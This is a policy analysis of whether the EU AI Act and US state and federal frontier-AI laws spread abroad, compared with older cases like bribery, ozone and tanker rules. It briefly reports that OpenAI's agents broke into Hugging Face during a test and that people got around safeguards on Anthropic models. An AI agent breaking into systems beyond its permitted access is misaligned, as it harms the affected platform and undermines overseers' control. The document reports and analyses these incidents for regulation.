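| Telling people about chatbots and AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing systems had until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

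The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out the powers the Commission has had over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test a model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Access to that market is valuable; Siegmann and Anderljung estimated in 2022 that the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world market for AI.

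### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions while the act was still a draft. Their reasoning about companies comes down to a comparison of costs. A company that stays in Europe will sell its European version everywhere if

D > L + V

Here D is what it costs a company to maintain a second version for markets outside Europe, L is the revenue it would lose in those markets because customers there like the European version less, and V is the extra running cost of following European rules there. If L is 5 and V is 1, the company will sell one version when D is more than 6. D is small for a notice on a chatbot and can be very large for a change in training.

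| Type of system | Spread through firms | Spread through law |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely | Possible |
| Hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Possible |
| Education, credit, infrastructure and policing | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly local | Possible |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Possible |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Possible |
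| Chatbots and AI-generated media | Likely for some, but probably weak | Unclear |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Unclear |

They thought the rules for high-risk systems might become the international standard for responsible AI, and that this could be the act's most important effect. They expected the most likely imitators to be countries that were smaller than the United States and China, traded heavily with Europe, and had no large AI companies to object. They considered China more likely than the American federal government to copy the act, but thought American states might adopt parts of it.

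### What the developers did

Nobody can yet test the predictions about high-risk products, because companies don't have to comply until the end of 2027. There is some evidence about general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list. Companies that did not sign must still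 comply with the act, but have to prove it another way.

The code's effect on the signatories' products outside Europe is less clear. Its safety chapter asks developers to assess a model's dangers and explain how they will manage them. A company that sells the same model everywhere needs to do this only once, so customers in Brazil also benefit from tests done to comply with the code. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks of this kind in 2023 and 2024. The code turned much of what they were doing into a legal standard, so their signatures are weak evidence that Europe changed their behaviour.

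Companies have also responded to the rules on AI-generated content. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling it. OpenAI, one of them, uses attached credentials and hidden watermarks, and has extended them to audio. Such marks can stay in a file when someone sends it abroad. But OpenAI began attaching credentials to images in early 2024, before the act became law, so here too it had started voluntarily.

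Developers can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta declined to license its new image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the EU, after complaining that regulation there was unpredictable. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, but the decision shows that a developer can leave part of the European market, especially if it gives its models away.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By October the Commission's AI Office was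 looking into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the act applies in these cases.

In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter whose signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

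### South Korea and other imitators

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The act's "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes AI used in health care, hiring and loan decisions. Companies must manage the risks of high-impact systems, explain how they work and provide human oversight. They must also tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output.

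South Korea's AI act leaves out the EU's list of banned uses and its large fines. The maximum penalty is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. The act also promotes the industry it regulates. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The government set the threshold for the safety duties on the largest models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure and the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

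The similarities and timing suggest that South Korea borrowed selectively from Europe, much as China did with data protection. It kept the EU's method of sorting uses by risk but dropped the penalties that would make foreign companies take the rules seriously.

South Korea's government has spent the first year of its AI Basic Act giving guidance rather than punishing anyone. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that an executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, presented this approach as a reference for other countries. Korean companies are less content. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions about the act by late September, 212 of them about the duty to inform users and label content. Companies also could not tell which systems counted as high-impact.

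AI laws elsewhere vary in how closely they resemble the EU's. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and sets no penalties for companies. A Canadian bill with rules for "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025 when the government suspended parliament. China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025, eleven months before the EU did.

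### The postponement

The EU has had trouble applying its own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, gives two main reasons. First, technical standards were late. The act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and secure, for example, but a company needs a standard to know which tests are good enough. Second, member states were slow to set up the bodies that supervise companies and check products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be the point of contact.

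The American government has also put pressure on Europe. In August 2025 it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In July 2026, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

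This pressure may have made European governments keener to delay, but it is probably not the main cause. The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, where most of the leading companies are American, but postponed the high-risk duties, which also fall on many European businesses. The amendment was one of ten packages intended to simplify European law on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. European leaders had asked for these packages because they worried about the burden on their own companies.

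The delay weakens the act's influence. Governments that want to see how the high-risk rules work before copying them will have little evidence until 2028 or later. Opponents of a similar law can point out that the European Union found its own too difficult to apply on time. Companies that might have built a compliant hiring system for Europe and then sold it elsewhere can put off doing so. Meanwhile, other governments are writing their own rules, which gives Europe less opportunity to set the standard.

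As a result, South Korea, which followed Europe's example, now applies its high-impact rules before Europe applies the ones they resemble. 이 and 남 (2026), in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, reported that Korean businesses expected little extra effect at home from European enforcement because South Korea's own act was already in force. If South Korea's rules work, other countries may copy them instead of Europe's. A delay could still increase European influence if it produces clear standards, since a foreign regulator can adopt a finished test more easily than a vague duty. But that benefit depends on the EU meeting its new dates.

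### From California to New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon capable of mass killing or that escapes its developer's control. New York and Illinois then passed laws that DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as very similar in scope and substance. The table draws mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

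| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
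| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Filings on who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

New York shortened the usual reporting deadline, raised the fines for repeat violations and made large developers file information about their ownership. Illinois kept all of these and added an audit requirement, which New York had dropped. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature originally approved such a requirement, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. The Illinois audits will check whether a company follows its own published framework, but they cannot make a company strengthen an undemanding one.

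American states have copied one another much more closely than any foreign country has copied the European Union. Their laws use the same threshold and many of the same definitions, and after New York's legislature had passed its bill, the state reworked it to match California's more closely. But the copying among states was not obviously faster. Illinois acted nine months after California. South Korea passed its act less than five months after the European one took effect, although the European draft had been public since April 2021.

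Several things made it easy for later states to copy California's law. They regulate the same few companies, which must comply with California's law anyway, so another similar law adds little to the companies' costs. Most of those companies have their headquarters in California, so legislators in New York and Illinois were not putting a large local industry at risk. They also had no reason to fear that California would gain a military or commercial advantage by cheating. In Simmons's terms, the later states had an incentive to copy the law and almost none to hold out.

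Resistance was also weaker because the companies were divided. Technology lobbyists fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them. A law that requires developers to publish a framework does little harm to one that already does so, and that developer benefits if its competitors must publish one too and the states' requirements match. Congress had not passed a law to displace the states' rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework without Congress.

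### Publishing a safety plan and limiting a model

The state laws and the European rules for general-purpose models mostly require developers to write down what they do, publish some of it and report when something goes wrong. Such duties cross borders easily, because a company can adapt the framework it wrote for California to meet Europe's rules, and anyone in Seoul or Beijing can read the published version. None of these laws sets a maximum size or capability for a model. They use compute thresholds only to determine which developers have extra duties.

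American legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The governor vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban on release in the RAISE Act, but the final law did not include it. The laws that both states eventually adopted kept the requirements that companies could meet mainly through paperwork.

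A real limit would be a greater burden, because a developer that obeyed it might have to give up a better model while a foreign competitor built one. The limit would also be harder to confine to a single market, because it would affect training.

The EU's bans don't restrict what developers may build either. In July 2026 the EU banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But according to the amendment, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate such images. The Commission can order a dangerous general-purpose model withdrawn only from the European market, so the developer could keep running it elsewhere and start training a more powerful one.

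## What separates the rules that spread from those that did not

The AI laws of Europe and the American states are too new, and require too little of developers, to show whether other countries would accept a real limit, so most of the evidence has to come from older rules. The table compares these and adds one unrelated to technology, the American ban on bribing foreign officials, which other rich countries matched only after twenty years. The interval is the time between the national rule and the date when other governments signed or adopted something similar.

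| Rule | First mover's share | Could others check compliance? | Cost to its own firms | What users could turn to | Triggering event | Interval | Outcome in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, US, 1969 | No market involved | No | None | Nuclear weapons, as a deterrent | None; a policy review | 2½ years | Treaty holds for most members; huge Soviet violation |
| Foreign bribery, US, 1977 | Among the largest exporters | Poorly; the evidence is abroad | Lost contracts, amount disputed | Honest bidding | Watergate; later, European scandals | 20 years | Laws in every OECD country, uneven enforcement |
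| CFC sprays, US, 1978 | Just under 30% of world CFC output | By self-reporting and air monitors | Low | Other propellants; little yet for refrigerators | Ozone hole, 1985 | 9½ years | CFCs phased out, with some illegal production |
| Nuclear exports, US, 1978 | 39% of exported reactor capacity, down from 86% | Yes, through the IAEA | Some lost orders | French and German reactors | Indian test, 1974; Iraq, 1991 | 14 years | Rule holds, with an exemption for India |
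| Double hulls, US, 1990 | A third of all tankers used its ports | Yes, in any port | 9–17% on the price of a ship | A known design | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 19 months | Half the world fleet by the end of 2002 |
| Encryption, US, 1990s | Dominant in software | No | Large, amount disputed | Foreign and free programs | None | Export limits: 1998; spare keys: never | Mostly abandoned by 2000 |
| Single-hull phase-out, EU, 2003 | 28% of tanker trade | Yes, in any port | Early retirement of ships | Double-hull tankers | *Prestige*, 2002 | 7 weeks | Similar rules for the world fleet |
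| Virus research, US, 2014 | Influence through grants only | No | None; 21 projects halted | Disputed | Anthrax accident, 2014 | None so far | Pause ended in 2017; new ban in 2026 |
| Advanced chips, US, 2022 | Nearly 90% of advanced equipment, with two allies | Partly | Lost Chinese sales | Chinese chips, smuggling, rental | None | 9–11 months, two allies | Machine controls hold; chips leak |
| AI Act, EU, 2024 | At least 15% of the AI market | Mostly by self-declaration | Not yet clear | Compliant versions | None | 4 months, South Korea, in part | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 |
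| Frontier AI law, California, 2025 | Home of most leading developers | Published plans | Low | Not needed | None | 3 months, New York | Similar laws in two states |

The American technology rules that ended in broad agreements took between about 19 months (double hulls) and 14 years (nuclear exports) to do so. These figures depend heavily on the starting date. The Carter administration had already asked for a second hull in 1977, about 15 years before the agreement. A short interval may only mean that governments had done most of their arguing before the law passed.

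Eleven cases cannot show how much each factor matters. Even if each of the five factors in the table were a yes-or-no question, there would be 32 possible combinations, so most have no example. The United States or one of its states moved first in nine of the eleven cases. The sample is also biased toward famous cases, because historians write about treaties and conspicuous failures but rarely write books about national limits that nobody abroad noticed. The likely causes also tended to occur together. Between 1990 and 1992, nuclear suppliers faced a collapsing market, the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, and comparing dates cannot fully separate their effects.

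A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. One counterexample would disprove the claim that rules never spread without a large market behind them.

### Twenty years alone on bribery

The bribery law came out of the Watergate hearings, which revealed that American companies had made secret payments to President Nixon's campaign and to foreign governments. More than 400 companies then admitted questionable payments abroad under an amnesty (Brewster 2017, *Enforcing the FCPA*). The aircraft maker Lockheed had paid over $100 million. The law's Senate sponsors worried less about morality than about the Cold War, because the scandals embarrassed friendly governments and made capitalism look corrupt. The chairman of Gulf Oil, a company caught up in the scandal, endorsed the bill (Sunlight Foundation 2016, *Influence Abroad*), while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the manufacturers' association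 opposed it.

Several senators expected the law to strengthen America's bargaining position in negotiating a treaty, but reaching one took much longer than they thought. At the United Nations, talks broke down over Cold War disputes and whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. In trade negotiations, other countries denied that corruption was a trade issue. Many let companies deduct bribes from their taxes, and the OECD's members could not agree even to recommend ending this until 1996.

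When Congress's audit office surveyed American companies in 1981, more than 30 percent of those with foreign business blamed the bribery ban for lost American sales. These were the opinions of companies that disliked the law, but Washington took them seriously. Brewster argues that successive administrations preserved the law by rarely enforcing it. Prosecutors and the securities regulator brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and 428 over the following twenty years. The ten largest penalties averaged less than $10 million in the earlier period and $484 million in the later one.

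By the mid-1990s economists had largely given up the idea that bribes help poor countries get around bad bureaucracies, and the World Bank had turned against corruption. Scandals at home left the German, French and British governments less able to defend bribery abroad. General Electric had also changed sides after paying $68.5 million in 1992, the largest bribery penalty of the law's first two decades. It banned bribes throughout the company and lobbied for a treaty that would bind its competitors. The OECD convention opened for signature in December 1997.

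The convention let American prosecutors pursue foreign companies with their home governments' help, so a crackdown no longer put American firms at a disadvantage. By 2016, seven of the ten largest penalties had been imposed on foreign companies, led by Siemens at $800 million. Brewster's explanation fits the timing, but a 2002 law against corporate fraud had also given prosecutors better tools, and more foreign companies had listed their shares in New York, which brought them under American jurisdiction.

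Other governments were slow to enforce their own new laws. In another article, Brewster points out that the convention states clearly which laws a member must pass but not what resources it must devote to enforcing them. By the end of 2008, only ten of the 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed even one case.

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, asked whether American prosecutions could change this. They followed the original signatories from 1998 to 2008 and measured how long each took to bring its first case. Once a country's companies had faced an American prosecution, the odds that the country would bring a first case of its own were about 21 times higher, with other variables held constant. Germany and Britain, for example, began enforcing only after American authorities had opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. An American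 prosecution might have this effect by alerting other companies to the risk, winning national prosecutors more money, or giving an opposition party something to campaign on. Farrell (2012), in *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law*, took the finding to mean that many countries do not act against their own companies until the United States raises the issue.

A 21-fold increase in the odds means a somewhat smaller increase in the probability. A country with a 2 percent chance of bringing its first case in a given year has odds of 1 to 49. Multiplied by 21, the odds become 21 to 49, or a 30 percent chance, which is fifteen times the original chance.

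Acorn and Allen (2021) later found a much weaker effect in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, using official OECD records up to 2018 for 29 countries. Their closest repeat of the original analysis put the increase at about 4.5 times. They found no reliable effect on countries that had already brought a first case. When they controlled for how much each country exports to places with high corruption, the effect on first cases was no longer statistically significant. If a country's companies sell a great deal in such places, both American and domestic prosecutors have more bribery to find, which could explain why the two kinds of case go together.

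Despite this result, American prosecutions may well have prompted some first cases. The final estimate for first cases is still positive, though its margin of error runs from roughly half the original odds to four and a half times those odds. But the twentyfold figure is too fragile to base a policy on.

### Market size

The double-hull rule is the strongest evidence in the table for the market-size claim, because tankers had to comply to enter American ports. The failure of the encryption controls is not evidence against the claim, because those controls set no conditions on imports.

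A rule can spread without a large market behind it when other governments have their own reasons to agree or would give up little by signing. No trade was at stake with biological weapons, yet a treaty was ready within two and a half years. A large market is also not always enough, as the European ban on hormone-treated beef showed. It helps to spread a rule when exporters must comply to sell there and complying costs them less than losing the sales.

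DeSombre reached much the same conclusion from a larger set of cases in American environmental policy, covering endangered species, air pollution and ocean fishing. She asked separately when the United States tries to export a domestic rule and when other countries give in. As Stevis explains in his review, she compared three reasons a country might give in. It might think the rule legitimate, want the environmental benefit for itself, or fear the consequences of refusing.

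The strongest predictor of success was a credible threat from a country with market power over the disputed good, weighed against what the change would cost the target. The greatest success was on ozone, and the worst failure was the attempt to control how other countries fished for tuna in their own waters. Legitimacy made no visible difference, since targets were no more willing to adopt rules with multilateral backing than rules the United States had made alone.

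That last finding seems to conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games, in which groups did better when a majority had to approve a trade link. However, DeSombre asked whether a particular target yielded to American pressure, while the games measured how well a whole group coordinated. A threat can change one country's behaviour even if threats are a poor way to coordinate many countries.

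Her cases may also understate self-interest. She identified attempts by looking for legislation in Congress, which tends to pick out disputes and miss countries that adopted a rule because they liked it. A list of sanctions actually imposed would understate how well threats work. DeSombre observes in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* that the most successful sanctions are those a state never has to impose, so such a list would consist largely of failures.

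Market power also works best against weaker countries. Shaffer (2001), in *Symbolic Politics and Normative Spins*, criticises American politics for favouring import bans, whose costs fall mostly on poorer countries, over paying those countries to protect the environment. Developing countries resisted such bans especially when no financial help came with them. The Multilateral Fund provided that help for CFCs. None of the tuna or shrimp disputes shows how well the threat of a ban would work against a rival with a market of similar size, such as China today.

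### Verification

States were slow to accept one rule they could police and accepted several they could not. The IAEA was already inspecting nuclear plants when Congress passed its export law, but the main suppliers took another 14 years to accept the same condition. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession of germ weapons, even though it provided for no inspectors. The Montreal Protocol relied on members' own figures, and shipping states accepted oil-discharge limits that nobody could enforce at sea.

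Requiring verification can make agreement harder. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without difficulty, but in 2001 it rejected a protocol that would have sent inspectors into its laboratories.

Its effect on compliance is much clearer. Tanker owners obeyed the rule that port inspectors could check, while the Soviet germ weapons programme and the Chinese CFC-11 factories grew where outside inspectors could not go. The bribery convention is a milder example, since governments passed laws that anyone could read but neglected prosecutions because nobody could easily demand them.

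So the record suggests that verification matters mainly after adoption. That may not hold for every limit.

 

No state in these cases gave up something it valued highly without a way to check on its rivals. Nixon's advisers saw little value in germ weapons, and a country that kept CFCs out of its spray cans lost almost nothing if its neighbours cheated. The Soviet Union valued its germ weapons and kept them. If governments see a technology as decisive, the lack of verification could well prevent agreement in the first place.

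### Three meanings of timing

People who say that a rule came at the right time may mean that it came before rivals had invested, after a shock, or once substitutes existed. These criteria can conflict. By 1987 Europe had already built large factories to make CFCs, so it was late to regulate them by the first criterion, but it was still early by the third because substitutes for the CFCs in refrigerators were years away.

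Acting before rivals had invested would probably have helped with nuclear exports, where France and Germany had reactor industries to protect by 1978, and with encryption, where foreign products were already on sale. But a late rule can still spread if it spares what companies have already built. Only 4 percent of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1990, so shipowners had invested almost entirely in the design that Congress was banning. The rule still spread in 19 months, and MARPOL made it tolerable by letting most existing ships sail until they were old. Acting early is also not always enough. Few companies had money at stake in dangerous virus research in 2014, yet no other government joined the pause.

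Shocks explain the dates of many agreements better than their contents. The tanker *Prestige* sank in November 2002, and within 13 months both the EU and the IMO had tightened their rules. But the *Amoco Cadiz* spill of 1978 led to no double-hull rule, and after India's nuclear test the nuclear suppliers came together but did not require full inspection. Covid-19 was a far greater disaster than any of these, yet it led to no international limit on virus research. Scientists still disagree about whether research caused it, whereas the source of the oil in both spills was clear.

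The table groups substitutes in a single column, but they can have opposite effects. Some help a limit spread by making it cheaper to follow, as a new propellant did when it replaced the dangerous gas. Others destroy a limit by making it easier to escape, as when a French reactor or a copy of PGP gave customers the same thing the United States was withholding.

Good substitutes do not guarantee that other countries will copy a rule. Most countries did not follow the American ban on CFC sprays, although other propellants were available. Substitutes for CFCs mattered most after the treaty, when they helped governments tighten it.

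### Companies that cannot escape the rule

What the first mover's own companies do about the cost of a rule seems to matter more to whether it spreads than the cost itself. The cost does not predict the outcome in any simple way, since the expensive double hull became standard while few countries copied the cheap spray ban.

DeSombre found that industry often fights a conservation rule at home and then, if it loses, joins environmentalists to impose the rule on foreigners. According to Shaffer, for example, Gulf Coast members of Congress sponsored a ban on importing shrimp caught without devices that protect sea turtles only after Louisiana and its shrimpers had failed in court to block the same requirement at home.

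DuPont came out for international limits when further American regulation looked hard to avoid, and General Electric did so after a record penalty. Software companies in the 1990s also faced a costly rule, but Congress was moving toward their position, so they had reason to keep fighting for repeal. This suggests that companies lobby to bind their rivals to a rule only when they no longer expect to escape it themselves. It may also help explain why a bribery treaty took twenty years, since prosecutors used the existing law only about twice a year, which gave most companies little reason to want a treaty.

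Industry's support is not always necessary. Biological weapons belonged to the state, so Nixon could give them up without asking any company. The support also does not have to be unanimous. The Illinois AI law passed over the objections of technology lobbyists, after Anthropic and OpenAI declined to join them.

### A draft on the table

Several of the faster agreements began with a text or a procedure that already existed. Britain had presented its draft on biological weapons months before Nixon's announcement. Governments added the double-hull rule to MARPOL through the treaty's amendment process, and the Vienna Convention gave them a framework for the limits on CFCs.

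The nuclear suppliers had no such process to rely on during the thirteen years when their group did not meet, and the American pause on virus research included no agreement for other countries to sign.

A draft text cannot create agreement where governments do not want the rule. The United States had a forum, an envoy and a proposal for spare encryption keys, but the OECD still declined to endorse such keys. A few governments can sometimes agree without a draft. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict chipmaking machines less than four months after the United States imposed its controls, without a treaty or a standing body. Preparation seems to matter most when dozens of governments have to agree, because negotiating a text from nothing can take longer than the alarm that brought them together lasts.

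## American AI proposals and talks with China by December 2026

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law limiting what a frontier developer could build. It had an executive order, an accord that six companies had signed, and several competing bills. It had also agreed to talk with China. Most of the bills would regulate developers but contained no requests or requirements for other governments.

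### Reviews that began as voluntary

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invited frontier developers to let federal agencies assess their models for national security risks before release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Around 1 October, six technology companies signed an accord that can bind only its signatories. A Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to American security agencies, so the voluntary reviews do little about the foreign developers that worry Washington most. Other governments could already copy voluntary testing from Britain, whose AI Safety Institute was testing some models before release in 2024.

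The administration's approach has since become less voluntary. In June, after researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed licences to export them. Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written a rule on weights, but its successor never enforced it. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as effectively the administration's current policy.

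The export licences affect other countries in the same way as the chip controls. They restrict which foreigners may have an American model but place no requirements on a foreign company that builds its own. A later president could also drop the policy without a vote in Congress, so other governments have little reason to base their own laws on it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department and divide developers into three tiers. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*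 (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register; report on the risks of internal use |
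| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Give a licensed auditor continuing access; receive a report at least every six months |

The lower tiers resemble the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the bill would have displaced on these subjects. The top tier goes further because a licensed auditor would judge whether a company's plan is good enough, while an Illinois auditor will check whether the company follows its own plan. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

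An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to suspend a model's release, internal use or training. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Each violation of an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who disobeyed on purpose could go to prison for up to ten years.

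None of the three state laws includes a power to stop training. Even that power would be an emergency measure applied to one model at a time, not a general limit that another country could match.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. Chinese developers have the strongest reason to do so because American export controls have left them short of advanced chips. A dangerous Chinese model might therefore fall below the threshold while a less efficient American one exceeded it.

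### A foreign company with American customers

The FRONTIER Act covers any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, so the Act would also cover a Chinese or French company that sold Americans access to a large enough model. That company would have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. A company that served only customers in China would not have to do either.

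The higher tiers are less certain to include foreign companies. The bill counts only development spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese developer could argue that paying for salaries and electricity in Hangzhou is neither kind of commerce, so it has not spent the $1 billion that would make it a large developer. It would then not need a safety framework or an audit, although an American rival with the same budget would need both. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a court might read the phrase more broadly.

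Courts might also read other parts of the bill narrowly. They presume that an American law does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not enough. Courts would probably uphold an order to stop selling a Chinese model in Texas, but not an order to stop training it in China.

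Even where the law applied, the government would need a way to enforce it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for a large developer that fails to register. That is trivial for a company with a billion-dollar budget, and the government could not collect it from a company with no property in the United States. Tanker owners who ignored the double-hull rule lost the American trade, but many Chinese developers have few American sales to lose because they publish their weights for anyone to download.

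An emergency order against an American model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of training models this way, which is called distillation. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A Chinese laboratory that copied the model on its own would probably not be bound.

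### The cooperation that dropped out

An earlier draft paid more attention to other countries. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan circulated the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer bill that also dealt with jobs, fraud and research. One of its titles included a section on international coalitions to align AI standards. The draft also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, several duties abroad:

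- working with allies on adversarial testing and shared test facilities
- coordinating with similar institutions in other countries so that testing standards are compatible
- evaluating models built by foreign competitors, and comparing those competitors' security practices with American ones

The draft treated allies as partners and other countries mainly as competitors to measure. Still, countries that test models the same way can compare results, which they would need to do before agreeing on any limit based on what a model can do.

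The July bill kept the rules for developers but contains no clause on trade, foreign governments or international agreements. The closest provision requires developers to build widely accepted international practices into their safety frameworks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists these beside national and industry practices. The requirement would let a foreign standard influence American companies, but it gives foreign governments no reason to adopt an American one.

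One clause could even hinder an agreement. Under the July text, the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. If a president agreed with China to hold back a certain kind of model for that reason, the commerce secretary would have to issue separate orders to each American developer and justify them again every 90 days, unless Congress passed a new law or the government could rely on some other ground. China would therefore have reason to doubt that the promise would last.

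The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as is normal in a law about companies. The American armed forces could therefore keep using AI in ways the bill treats as dangerous in private hands, and a rival may worry most about the armed forces.

### Stronger bills after the summer

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Senate negotiators had their own draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

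Two months later the override had lost support. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November that leaves stronger state laws in place. On the same day Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. By 4 December the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act. The comparison below relies mostly on Hashim and colleagues.

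| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce secretary can block a model | No release without approval |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
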